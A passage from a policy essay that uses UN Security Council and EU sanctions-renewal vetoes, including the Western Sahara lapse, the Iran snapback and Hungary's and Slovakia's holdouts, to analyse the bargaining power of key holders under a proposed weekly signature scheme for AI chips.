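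### The end of the Western Sahara mission

The most recent lapse, on October 31, 2026, involved the UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara. The UN sent peacekeepers there in 1991 to monitor a ceasefire and prepare a referendum on the territory's future, but the referendum never took place. Morocco controls most of the territory, and the Polisario Front, backed by Algeria, wants independence.

The United States proposed extending the mission for another year under a new name. According to Gaston's *Beyond the Veto*, the US draft also called Morocco's plan for self-government under Moroccan rule the "only basis" for further talks. Russia objected that this decided the outcome in advance, and proposed renewing the mission on its existing terms.

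Eleven members voted for the American draft on October 30, and Russia vetoed it. The Russian draft then got three votes in favor, with eleven abstentions and the United States against, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). With only three votes, the Russian draft would have failed even without the American vote against it, though some reports call that vote a second veto. The mission's mandate ran out the next day, and the UN began to close the mission down.

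Neither side in the territory had much reason to prevent this. Morocco regarded the mission as outdated. Its foreign minister said the government had known about the Russian veto days in advance and chose not to renegotiate, according to *Morocco Closes Minurso Chapter After Russian Veto* (Al Mouahidi, 2026). The Polisario Front's representative was also satisfied because the American draft had failed, according to *UN Confirms Start of Process to Wind Up Western Sahara Mission* (allAfrica, 2026).

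Russia could end the mission, but it could not use that threat to get much from Morocco or the United States, because both preferred a lapse to a renewal on Russia's terms. The people with the most to lose were those living near the ceasefire line, who had no vote and nothing to offer Russia. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that fighting might escalate, and Gaston points out that the UN would lose its ability to monitor the area and calm tensions there.

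### The Iran snapback

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and the Council lifted the sanctions that it had imposed since 2006. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. If Iran later broke the deal, an ordinary resolution to restore the sanctions could be stopped by a Russian or Chinese veto. The negotiators therefore designed a procedure, called the snapback, in which a veto would have the opposite effect. It appears in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015):

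1. Any state in the deal can notify the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.
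4. The state that complained can stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the problem has been solved.

Sanctions relief normally continued without a vote, but after a complaint it continued only if the Council passed a resolution to renew it. France, the United Kingdom and the United States could each file a complaint and then veto that resolution. Germany could also file a complaint but had no veto, so it would have needed a permanent member to veto the resolution or enough members to withhold their support to keep it below nine votes.

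The resolution records Iran's threat to treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its side of the deal. It also softened the default slightly by protecting contracts that companies had signed before the sanctions came back, as long as the work was consistent with the deal.

#### The attempt in 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and tried to use the snapback in August 2020. It argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and that leaving a non-binding political agreement could not change this (United Nations, 2020). Most other Council members replied that a country that had left the deal was no longer a participant.

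In September 2020, the Trump administration announced that UN sanctions on Iran were back in force. Almost every other government treated them as still lifted, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim the following February.

#### Its use in 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, known as the E3, were still in the deal. By 2025, Iran had more than 40 times the amount of enriched uranium the deal permitted, some of it close to weapons grade. Iran had also stopped cooperating with UN nuclear inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June.

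Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) says that the E3 offered to postpone the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The E3 had to act soon because Resolution 2231 was due to expire on October 18, and the snapback would expire with it. They also wanted to finish the process before Russia took over the Council presidency in October.

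The E3 notified the Council on August 28, and the 30-day deadline led Iran to make a partial concession. On September 10, the head of the inspection agency announced an agreement with Iran on how its inspectors might return. But the agreement set no dates, and nobody could check before the 30 days ended whether Iran was carrying it out. The E3 decided that the agreement was not enough.

On September 19, the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. It got four votes in favor, too few to pass, with nine against and two abstentions, so Britain, France and the United States did not need their vetoes. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal for six months failed by the same vote a week later, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions were due to return at the end of September 27.

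#### Were the sanctions legally restored?

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, argued that the E3 had lost the right to complain because they had broken their own promises, by not delivering the economic benefits Iran expected after the United States left the deal and by keeping some of their own sanctions. He called any use of the snapback "null and void". Russia added that the E3 had not first completed the deal's procedure for settling disputes. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records Russia's claim that there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" to use the snapback.

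The E3 replied that there was "clear factual evidence" of Iran's violations. They had also started the dispute procedure in January 2020 but later suspended it.

The E3 seem to have the better case. Unlike the United States in 2020, they had never left the deal. Resolution 2231 requires only that a participant believes there has been a serious breach. It encourages participants to use the dispute procedure but does not require it. Russia's objection has some basis in the deal, which sets out up to 35 days of discussion before anyone goes to the Council. But the resolution makes nobody responsible for deciding who is right.

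The disagreement has therefore continued. According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, Russia maintains that Resolution 2231 expired on October 18, 2025, and that the Council has closed its file on Iran. But under its terms, the resolution would not expire on that date if the sanctions had already returned.

The restored sanctions came with a panel of experts to monitor them. The panel needed renewal in September 2026, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal. Lederer (2026), in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, reports that the sanctions are still in effect, and the British government says they bind every country, according to Newsroom America. As in the North Korean case, the sanctions had no renewal date and outlasted the panel.

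### Do countries pay for votes?

Governments rarely admit to buying votes, but aid statistics give some indirect evidence of it. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker compared the aid that developing countries received while on the Council with what they received at other times. American aid was 59 percent higher during a Council term, and UN aid 8 percent higher.

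A typical country received about $16 million more a year in aid from the United States while it served on the Council, and about $45 million more in years when the Council dealt with major crises. Aid rose around the time a country joined the Council and fell after it left. This timing makes it less likely that the extra money went to countries that were becoming more important for other reasons.

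Later research is consistent with this. In 2009, Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found that elected members were more likely to receive loans from the International Monetary Fund, in which the United States has the largest vote. In 2015, they found that the Fund attached about 30 percent fewer conditions to these members' loans.

A state can also be punished for its vote. In November 1990, Yemen voted against authorizing force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. An American official told Yemen's ambassador that this was the most expensive "no" vote Yemen had ever cast, and the United States cut its aid to Yemen.

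These studies don't directly measure what a veto is worth, because they cover elected members, which have no veto, and the permanent members do not depend on American aid. Multiplying the $16 million by the ratios in the table of indices would value a permanent member's vote at anywhere from $40 million to about $1.6 billion a year, which is too wide a range to be useful. The studies do show that governments will pay for the vote of an elected member, even though it is one of ten and cannot block anything alone. A key holder could halt global AI compute alone, and so would have much more to sell.

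### Making vetoes public

In April 2022, the General Assembly decided to meet within ten working days of every veto. The Assembly cannot overrule the Council, but the country that cast the veto has to hear what other governments think of the veto and can explain its vote.

Vetoes have continued. The Assembly debated the vetoes on the Syrian crossing in July 2023 and the North Korea panel in April 2024, but neither debate restored what had been vetoed. After the veto of the Iran panel in 2026, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, acknowledged that such meetings "cannot substitute" for effective action by the Council, according to *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026). The November debate on Western Sahara stopped after two days with speakers still waiting and no date set to resume, according to *La Asamblea General deja sin concluir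 el debate sobre el veto ruso* (Observer, 2026), published on an advocacy site.

The rule may have discouraged some vetoes. It has not stopped permanent members from using the veto on matters they care about, even when 11 or 13 of the 15 members were on the other side. Publicity might have more effect on an international secretariat that depends on its reputation, but a government already willing to anger most of the Council is unlikely to give way because of a debate.

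### What would be different with chips

The Council has no direct means of turning sanctions on or off, so it relies on customs officers, banks and governments to act on its decisions, and they can refuse. Most of the world ignored the American snapback in 2020, and Russia rejects the 2025 one. When the Council's permission for aid to Syria ended, the UN could still negotiate with Damascus, and the countries that wanted to monitor North Korea could hire their own investigators.

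If one of the three key holders refused to sign, the chips would stop even if the other two and a hundred countries agreed that the refusal broke the rules. They would stay off until the holder signed or someone found a way around the lock. More than a year after the snapback, governments still disagree about whether it was valid. Under Buterin's rule, they would have to settle a similar dispute before the end of the week to avoid a halt.

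The signatures are also useful for enforcing a halt. Russia can keep trading with Iran because it considers the UN sanctions invalid, but an army that considered a halt invalid could not restart its chips without the required signatures.

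## Unanimous renewal of sanctions in the European Union

The EU's sanctions on Russia resemble Buterin's rule more closely than most Security Council decisions do, because they expire unless the 27 member states renew them unanimously. Until 2026, a renewal normally lasted six months, and some governments regularly made demands just before the deadline.

### Where EU law requires unanimity

The EU makes most of its laws by qualified majority. A proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, passes if the states supporting it number at least 15 of the 27 and together have at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Blocking a proposal takes at least four states, so even France, Germany and Italy could not block one by themselves.

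Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union requires unanimity for almost all foreign policy decisions, including those to impose or renew sanctions. Ministers then need only a qualified majority to pass the regulation that makes banks and companies apply the economic measures, but they cannot pass it without a unanimous decision first.

As in the Security Council, an abstention does not block a decision.

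Governments chose to give sanctions end dates, which the treaty does not require. These end dates created renewal votes and made each state's veto much stronger.

### Two sets of sanctions

The EU has two main sets of sanctions on Russia, which expire separately. The economic or "sectoral" sanctions restrict trade, finance, energy and technology with military uses, according to *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). They came up for renewal at the end of January and July.

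The other set of sanctions applies to a list of about 3,000 people and organizations. The EU freezes their assets, forbids anyone to give them money and bans the people from traveling to its territory. The list came up for renewal every mid-March and mid-September, so governments faced four deadlines a year across the two sets.

The list is easier to bargain over, since governments can remove one name and keep the rest. A lapse would also be hard to reverse, because owners could move their money out of Europe within hours of the freeze ending, and a new vote the following week would not recover it.

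Neither set of sanctions has lapsed since the EU introduced both in 2014. The Security Council, by contrast, let the Syrian aid crossings and the Western Sahara mission expire.

### Hungary and the 50 billion euros for Ukraine

Hungary's best-known holdout was over aid to Ukraine rather than sanctions. In December 2023, EU leaders wanted to provide Ukraine with 50 billion euros over four years, 33 billion in loans and 17 billion in grants. The plan required changing the EU's seven-year budget, which also needs unanimity, though under a different treaty.

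The Commission was then withholding about 30 billion euros from Hungary, mostly because of concerns about corruption and the independence of its courts. On December 13, the day before the leaders met, it released about 10 billion of that. At the summit, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán left the room so that the other 26 leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine, which he had threatened to block. A few hours later, he vetoed the 50 billion.

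The Commission denied that the 10 billion was a concession. It said Hungary had passed the requested court reforms and was entitled to the money. The European Parliament thought the reforms were inadequate and took the Commission to court in March 2024. Orbán himself connected the two issues. The morning after the summit, he told Hungarian radio that the budget talks were a chance to get all the money Hungary was due, not just half or a quarter of it.

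This is good evidence that Hungary was using its veto to get funds. It does not prove that the Commission paid Orbán to leave the room, although the timing makes it easy to suspect.

Orbán also demanded that leaders vote every year on continuing the payments to Ukraine. This would have replaced a single decision with a series of renewal votes and given Hungary three more vetoes before the program ended. The other leaders refused. They could have lent Ukraine the money outside the EU budget, which would have been slower and more complicated but did not need Hungary's consent. They could also put pressure on Hungary. A few days before the next summit, the *Financial Times* reported that EU officials had written a paper on how a permanent loss of EU funds would damage the Hungarian economy.

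On February 1, 2024, Orbán dropped his veto. In return, he got a yearly debate without a vote, and a possible review after two years.

### Hungary's demands in early 2025

The economic sanctions were due to expire on January 31, 2025. At the start of that month, Ukraine had stopped carrying Russian gas to central Europe after a contract with Gazprom ended. Orbán held up the renewal and demanded that the gas flow again.

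On January 27, Hungary agreed to renew the sanctions for another six months. In return, the Commission issued a statement promising to keep discussing gas supplies with Ukraine and to involve Hungary in the talks. Hungary presented the statement as a guarantee of its energy security, but it got very little of what it had originally asked for, and the gas supplies did not resume. The EU also had no power to grant what Hungary wanted, since Ukraine is not a member.

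Hungary did better in March, when the list was up for renewal. It vetoed the proposal three times in one week, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU renews sanctions on Russia after being held to ransom* (2025). It first wanted the EU to remove nine people, according to TVP World's *EU renews sanctions on Russian individuals and entities*, or eight, according to the research company Kharon. The other governments refused to remove two of the most prominent, the bankers Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven. On March 14, a day before the deadline, they agreed to remove three others: Russian sports minister Mikhail Degtyarev, businessman Viatcheslav Moshe Kantor, and Gulbakhor Ismailova, a sister of the Russian-Uzbek metals billionaire Alisher Usmanov.

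Agence Europe's *EU Member States agree to renew individual sanctions* (2025) lists a fourth man, Vladimir Rashevsky, who used to run a large fertilizer company. Novaya Gazeta Europe includes him among the people Hungary wanted removed, but TVP World reports that he came off the list because the legal case against him was weak, not because of political pressure.

Both could be true. People on the sanctions list can challenge their inclusion in the EU's courts, so governments have a reason to drop cases they expect to lose. Diplomats also have a reason to describe a concession as a legal correction, because admitting they gave in would encourage further demands.

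### Slovakia's failed attempt and the first twelve-month renewal

In March 2026, Slovakia asked the EU to remove Usmanov and Fridman and warned that it might otherwise block renewal of the whole sanctions list. The request may have started outside the EU. Ukrainska Pravda's *EU extends personal sanctions over Russian aggression, with some exceptions* (2026) says Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, reportedly asked Slovak Prime Minister Robert Fico to get Usmanov removed.

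Hungary supported Slovakia but did not join a veto, and Slovakia backed down hours before the deadline, according to Belga's *EU extends Russia sanctions after last-minute deal*. The EU renewed the list for six months with both men still on it. It removed two other people and five who had died, according to EEAS (2026).

Slovakia alone could have ended the sanctions on some 2,600 people and organizations by voting against renewal. It gave way, probably because its threat was not very believable. Slovakia receives a lot of money from the EU and would still have needed the other governments' goodwill on many matters after the sanctions lapsed.

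In June, EU leaders agreed to renew the economic sanctions for twelve months instead of six. This was the first renewal of that length, according to ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026), which describes the six-month votes as an opportunity for blackmail. The sanctions now run until July 31, 2027.

EU leaders were able to agree on a 12-month extension of sanctions against Russia after Péter Magyar replaced Orbán as Hungary's prime minister. Teraz.sk's *Lídri EÚ sa dohodli na predĺžení sankcií voči Rusku o 12 mesiacov* (2026) reports that at the same summit, all 27 states agreed on a common statement about Ukraine for the first time since March 2025, when Orbán had refused to sign one. The rules had not changed, so holding fewer unanimous votes still required every state's agreement. Governments got that agreement when the most frequent holdout lost office.

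Even then, Bulgaria was delaying the next package of new sanctions, but this did not affect the twenty already in force.

### The deadlock of September 2026

Most governments also wanted to renew the list for twelve months, but Slovakia blocked this at a meeting of ambassadors on September 2. It wanted to keep the six-month cycle and remove two names, according to *EU se neshodla na prodloužení sankcí proti ruským občanům, proti bylo Slovensko* (Machová, 2026). Machová cites a *Politico* report that the six-month cycle was a compromise to satisfy Orbán. That compromise can only be part of the explanation, because the list already had a six-month limit when the EU created it in March 2014.

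France then surprised the other governments by siding with Slovakia over Usmanov. Zoria's *EU sanctions rollover stalls over Russian oligarch Usmanov* (2026) reported that by September 12, ambassadors had one meeting left before every listing expired. They used it to extend the list by one week, from September 15 to September 22, according to Euronews' *French-Slovak veto deepens EU deadlock on Russia sanctions renewal* (2026).

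Luxembourg asked for Fridman's removal too, while he was claiming $16 billion from it in a legal dispute. Latvia, which strongly supports Ukraine, refused to remove either man from the sanctions list and became the last holdout.

The governments reached an agreement on September 22, the last day, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *EU renews Russia sanctions* (2026). They removed both billionaires from the list and renewed the rest of it for three years, with Latvia abstaining.

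| Government | What it wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | Usmanov and Fridman off the list; renewal every six months | Both came off, but the renewal lasts 36 months |
| France | Usmanov off the list | He came off, and Azerbaijan pardoned a French prisoner the next day |
| Luxembourg | Fridman off the list | He came off |
| Latvia | Both men to stay on the list | Both came off, and France agreed to talks with Latvia on nuclear deterrence |
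| Most others | A longer renewal | They got three times the length they had proposed |

Reports differ on who else abstained. The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026) names Belgium, while Großwald's *Council Renews the EU's Russia Individual Listings for 36 Months* (2026) names Estonia. Großwald also reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania put both men on their own national lists.

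#### Why France held out

France cited national security, but a senior diplomat in Brussels told the news agency AFP that France wanted Usmanov taken off the sanctions list to free French prisoners, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Azerbaijan pardons Frenchman after EU lifts sanctions on oligarchs*. On September 23, Azerbaijan's president pardoned 20 people, including Martin Ryan, a French businessman jailed there on spying charges.

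Euronews' *EU renews Russia sanctions but removes Usmanov at France's request* (2026) presents the link between Usmanov's delisting and Azerbaijan's pardon as fact, while Meduza's *Azerbaijan pardons French businessman Martin Ryan after EU lifts sanctions* (2026) attributes it to media reports. Azerbaijan's announcement gave other reasons, including the prisoners' health and family circumstances. The pardon came within a day of the delisting, which makes a deal very likely, even though neither government's official reason mentioned one.

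If so, Azerbaijan, a country outside the EU, got the sanctions on Usmanov lifted by offering something to a single member. It needed only one of the 27 governments to care more about getting the prisoner back than about annoying the others. If an outsider bribed a key holder in the same way, the other holders might learn of it only when that holder's signature failed to arrive.

#### What each side gave up

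Slovakia and France agreed to three years of sanctions in return for the removal of two names out of about 3,000, which might seem a small concession. They also gave up later chances to make demands. Under the old cycle, there would have been five more renewal votes before September 2029, and every government could have made new demands at each one.

But the deal also showed other governments that a holdout can succeed. Slovakia tried to have the same two names removed in March and failed, then succeeded six months later with France's help. Luxembourg made its request only after France did. Ukraine's foreign minister called the removals "shameful and unjustifiable", and the Kremlin said the EU should now lift its sanctions on all Russian businessmen.

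Latvia's role is harder to explain with the bargaining models. It had more reason than most to fear a lapse, because the sanctions are meant to weaken a neighbor it sees as a threat. A holder in that position should have trouble convincing anyone it would refuse. But France may have been in a hurry to get its prisoner home, and Latvia's government would have found it embarrassing to vote for the deal. Prime Minister Andris Kulbergs announced the nuclear talks when he explained the abstention, which suggests that they helped persuade Latvia to abstain, though he did not say that it had abstained in return for them.

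### How the EU weakens a single veto

The EU has several ways to limit holdouts. The simplest, and one of the most useful, is to let a government abstain, as Latvia did, so that a renewal can pass without its vote.

Article 31 also allows a stronger form of abstention, called constructive abstention. A state that makes a formal declaration when it abstains does not have to apply the decision, but it must accept that the decision commits the EU and must not obstruct it. The decision fails if the states that do this make up at least a third of the member states and at least a third of the EU's population.

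In 2022, Austria, Ireland and Malta used constructive abstention when the EU began paying for weapons for Ukraine, and Hungary used it when the EU set up a mission to train Ukrainian soldiers. Constructive abstention suits projects that can go ahead with fewer countries, but is less suitable for asset freezes, which work best when every country's banks take part. It also doesn't help when a government is holding out for a concession, because that government would lose its leverage by abstaining.

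#### Clauses that allow majority voting

Article 31 already permits majority votes on some foreign policy decisions, such as those that put an earlier unanimous decision into effect. Even then, a state can stop the vote by citing "vital and stated reasons of national policy." If no compromise follows, the matter can go to the national leaders, who must decide unanimously.

The leaders could also move whole areas of foreign policy to majority voting, except for military and defense matters. In 2018, the Commission proposed doing this for sanctions. In 2023, nine governments formed a group to promote more majority voting in foreign policy. But the leaders would have to agree to the change unanimously, so any state could block it.

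France and Luxembourg, both founding members of that group, insisted on concessions in September 2026 before the EU could renew its sanctions list. Governments that dislike unanimity in general may still use it when they want something badly enough.

#### Article 122 and the frozen Russian assets

In December 2025, the EU found a way to maintain its most valuable measure, the freeze on about 210 billion euros of the Russian central bank's assets, without unanimity. Most of the money was at Euroclear, a financial company in Belgium. The assets had been frozen since 2022 under the economic sanctions, so a single veto at any six-monthly renewal could have released them.

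The Commission turned to Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a qualified majority take "measures appropriate to the economic situation." It argued that sending so much money back to Russia would seriously harm the EU's economy. On December 12, the member states approved a ban on returning the assets. Hungary and Slovakia voted against it, but together they have only about 3 percent of the EU's population.

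The ban does not need renewal every six months and is meant to stay until the economic danger has passed, Russia has ended the war and Ukraine has received compensation. The assets now stay frozen unless a majority agrees to release them, whereas before, a single member state could free them by refusing to renew the freeze.

This also reduced the value of every later veto on the economic sanctions. A government that blocked a renewal could still end the trade restrictions, but it could no longer release the 210 billion euros.

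Orbán called the vote unlawful. Critics have a reasonable case, because governments used an economic emergency power for something they had previously treated as foreign policy, and so avoided the unanimity that foreign policy requires. The Commission's answer is also reasonable, because such a large transfer would have economic effects. That argument would be much weaker for a travel ban on a Russian official, so Article 122 probably could not cover the whole sanctions list.

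### Why some smaller states want to keep the veto

Malta has about 0.1 percent of the EU's population and Germany has almost 19 percent. Under majority voting, large states can often build a winning coalition without consulting Malta, but they have to at least consult it when a decision must be unanimous. As militarily neutral states, Ireland, Malta and Austria also do not want other countries to decide their position on a conflict.

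In 2020, for example, Cyprus blocked sanctions on Belarusian officials over a rigged election because it wanted the EU to act against Turkey, which was exploring for gas in waters that Cyprus claims. Cyprus gave way after about a month, when EU leaders threatened Turkey with sanctions. Many governments saw the veto as hostage-taking, but Cyprus, with fewer than a million voters and Turkish troops on part of its island, had few other ways to make the EU treat its dispute as urgent.

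The costs of foreign policy can also fall on one country. In late 2025, most EU governments wanted to use frozen Russian assets to fund a loan to Ukraine. Most of the assets were in Belgium, which feared that Russia would sue and that it would have to pay. The others could probably have outvoted Belgium, but in December they decided to borrow the money on the markets instead. If they had been willing to overrule Belgium, it would have had good reason to want a veto.

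Another argument for unanimity is that it helps enforcement. National police, banks and customs offices carry out EU sanctions, and a government that lost the vote might not make much effort. Unanimity makes each government partly responsible for the decision.

The events of September 2026 support both sides. Latvia, with fewer than two million people, got the attention of a nuclear power. But it did not get what it wanted on the sanctions, and France and Slovakia could not have held up the list under majority voting. In March, Latvia had "actively opposed" politically motivated removals, according to the Latvian Foreign Ministry's *EU Member States agree to extend sanctions against Russia* (2026), and Slovakia backed down. The result changed when France, a large state, joined Slovakia, so having the same formal veto does not make states equally powerful.

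The case for unanimity seems strongest when a decision would place new burdens on a state that objects. It is weaker for renewals, where a state can threaten to undo something it has already accepted. However, expiry dates may make a cautious state more willing to agree to sanctions, because it knows it can reconsider in six months.

### What a weekly deadline would do

Governments have already lengthened the renewal cycle for their main sanctions on Russia, and the list now runs until September 22, 2029 (Council of the EU, *Ukraine's territorial integrity*, 2026). In October 2026, they renewed a smaller set of sanctions, for sabotage and other hostile acts by Russia, for one year (Council of the EU, *Russia’s hybrid activities*, 2026). Buterin's rule would instead shorten the cycle.

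| | EU sanctions on Russia | Chip signing under Buterin's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Default outcome | Sanctions end, and frozen money can leave at once | Chips stop until the missing signature arrives |
| Length of renewal | Usually six months until 2026; now one year for economic sanctions and three for the list | One week |
| Scope for partial deals | Governments can drop a few names and keep thousands | None, because one permission covers every chip |
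| Legal alternatives | Abstention, national sanctions, and majority votes under Article 122 for some measures | None that the chips would accept |

For one week in September 2026, the EU's sanctions list was in force under a one-week extension, the same length as Buterin's permission. Slovakia and France both agreed to that extension while blocking a longer one. They wanted concessions and had little to gain from a lapse, so they kept the sanctions in force while they negotiated. A key holder might likewise sign every Monday while it pressed its demand. A weekly deadline may therefore produce fewer halts than the number of disputes would suggest.

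Weekly renewal would also leave very little time to settle a serious dispute. The September deadlock lasted 20 days, from the first failed meeting to the final deal, and involved talks between senior politicians in Europe and New York. Twenty days is almost three weekly renewal periods, and at each deadline every government that was still unhappy would have had to agree to a temporary extension.

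EU governments also tend to settle at the last moment. They reached agreement one day before the list expired in March 2025, hours before it expired in March 2026, and on the final day in September 2026. Such delays are manageable when renewal comes twice a year. If key holders settled this late on more frequent renewals, data center operators could often be unsure until the last moment whether they could keep running.

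A concession to a key holder would also achieve less. In September, two delistings secured the rest of the list for three years. A key holder would give only one signature in return for a concession, and could ask for another the following week. It might promise to sign for three years, but unless it signed the permissions in advance, the other parties would have to trust it to sign all 156 weekly permissions.

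## What the other parties can do when one holder refuses

Governments and companies that want a missing signature can pay for it, wait for the holder to give in, retaliate, or put someone else in charge of the key. They can also reduce their need for the signature by keeping older chips or making new ones that run without permission.

### Paying or waiting

Meeting the holder's demand restarts the chips fastest, but the holder can halt them again the following week just as easily. The other parties can limit the damage by offering something they can take back. If they lower a tariff only for as long as the holder keeps signing, a holder that refused again would lose the lower tariff as well as its own computing. A lump sum or a prisoner's release can't be taken back, so it gives the holder nothing extra to lose.

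Waiting works best if the holder expects it. In the earlier example, the holder loses 2 per week during a halt and wants a concession worth 10, so it has no reason to start a halt that it expects to last more than five weeks. But the users would lose 50 in those five weeks. If they would lose only 10 by conceding, few people would believe they were willing to wait.

They would be more convincing if they had prepared. Hospitals and banks could keep older software that works without AI, and cloud companies could decide in advance which customers get the remaining computing power. If this cut the users' loss from 10 a week to 3, they would lose 15 over five weeks. That is still more than the concession, but accepting the loss might be worthwhile if it discouraged the other two holders from refusing too.

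A holder that sincerely fears a catastrophe may not give in, no matter how long the users wait. Governments could still use that time to examine the system that worried the holder, which might settle the dispute.

### Retaliating

Retaliation makes refusing more expensive for the holder, but it usually costs the other side something too. Suppose it costs the holder p for each week of refusal and costs the users k. If talks fail, the holder now loses c + p and the users lose V + k, so Nash's formula gives:

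t = (V − c)/2 − (p − k)/2

With V = 10 and c = 2, sanctions that cost the holder 6 and the users 1 would lower the payment from 4 to 1.5. An embargo that cost the holder 1 and the users 3 would raise it to 5, because the users would be more eager to settle. The formula also assumes that the holder believes the users would retaliate, and the users may find it as hard to prove that they would as the holder finds it to prove that it would refuse.

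If a state controls a key, others can cut off its exports and foreign loans. If an international secretariat controls it, the easier targets are its officials, who have bank accounts and travel abroad. In 2025, the United States, which is not a member of the International Criminal Court, imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges over investigations of Americans and Israelis. A government could do the same to officials who had stopped its chips, whether they had asked for a bribe or found a real danger in a military project.

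### Putting someone else in charge of the key

A chip cannot tell who used a key, so a new director could sign with the same key as the old director. Member states have removed the head of an international body before. In April 2002, the United States led a campaign against José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani blamed American anger at his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which might have weakened the case for war. At a special session, 48 states voted to remove him, 7 voted against, and 43 abstained. An international labor tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get the job back.

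The special session took place about a month after a motion of no confidence failed. If the chips had needed permission every week, they could have been off for most of that month. If a state controls the key, its voters might replace the government, as Hungary's did in 2026, but other countries cannot decide when that happens.

The country where a key holder has its offices could act faster, because its police could seize the signing equipment. So the choice of host countries would matter almost as much as the choice of key holders. A holder that expected a raid might destroy its key first, and the chips would then stay off unless their designers had included a way to replace the key.

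### Keeping chips that need no signature

Chips outside the scheme reduce what a holder can demand for a signature, as the earlier example showed, but they also leave more computing power available to a dangerous AI system during a justified halt. The table shows both effects for a single holder, again with V = 10 and c = 2, assuming that value is proportional to computing power.

| Share of computing outside the scheme | Payment to the holder | Cut in computing if the holder refuses |
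|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.95 | 99% |
| 10% | 3.5 | 90% |
| 30% | 2.5 | 70% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 80% | 0 | 20% |

Buterin wants to cut the world's computing by 90 to 99 percent in an emergency. The payment hardly changes within that range. It would fall to 1.5 only if half of the world's computing kept running.

If users saved the remaining chips for their most valuable work, and a tenth of the computing preserved 40 percent of the value, the payment would fall to 2. A refusal would still cut computing by 90 percent. But an army or company running the system that caused the alarm might consider that system its most valuable work and use the remaining chips to keep it running.

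A state with its own unsigned chips might gain from a halt. Suppose it has 5 percent of the world's computing in such chips, and everyone else's unsigned chips make up another 5 percent. When the covered chips stop, its share of the computing still running rises from 5 to 50 percent. If it also controlled a key, it would have a reason to refuse without demanding anything in return.

#### Buterin's reply about defection

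A critic told Buterin that a pause on this scale was naive without military enforcement. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that it would be difficult, but thought it less difficult than other kinds of pause because the hardware would enforce it. Governments would make the key decisions before the dangerous period began. A government that defected later would have to manufacture new hardware, which would take months to prepare, instead of secretly flipping a few switches.

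This is a good answer to the worry that governments would abandon a pause as soon as it became inconvenient. But the same delay would trap the victims of a holdout. If replacement chips took six months to arrive, the users in the example would lose 260 while they waited, so meeting almost any demand would cost them less.

A government that feared extortion would therefore want to stockpile unsigned chips before any dispute began. Others could not easily tell whether it was protecting itself from a greedy key holder or planning to ignore a justified halt. Buterin's reply is weakest against this slow defection, because the government could spend months preparing while the chips were still running.

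### The American cut-off of June 2026

Governments experienced a sudden AI shutdown on a small scale in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On the evening of June 12, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

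The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required Anthropic to get a license before exporting the models or giving any foreign person access to them. Treating access to a model as an export was new; the Commerce Department had previously advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

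Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including several weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time.

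On June 26, the department let selected American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The order had lasted 18 days. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* records the same start and end dates.

#### How European governments responded

The European Commission objected within two days. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the risks of such models a shared challenge (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). On June 15, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026).

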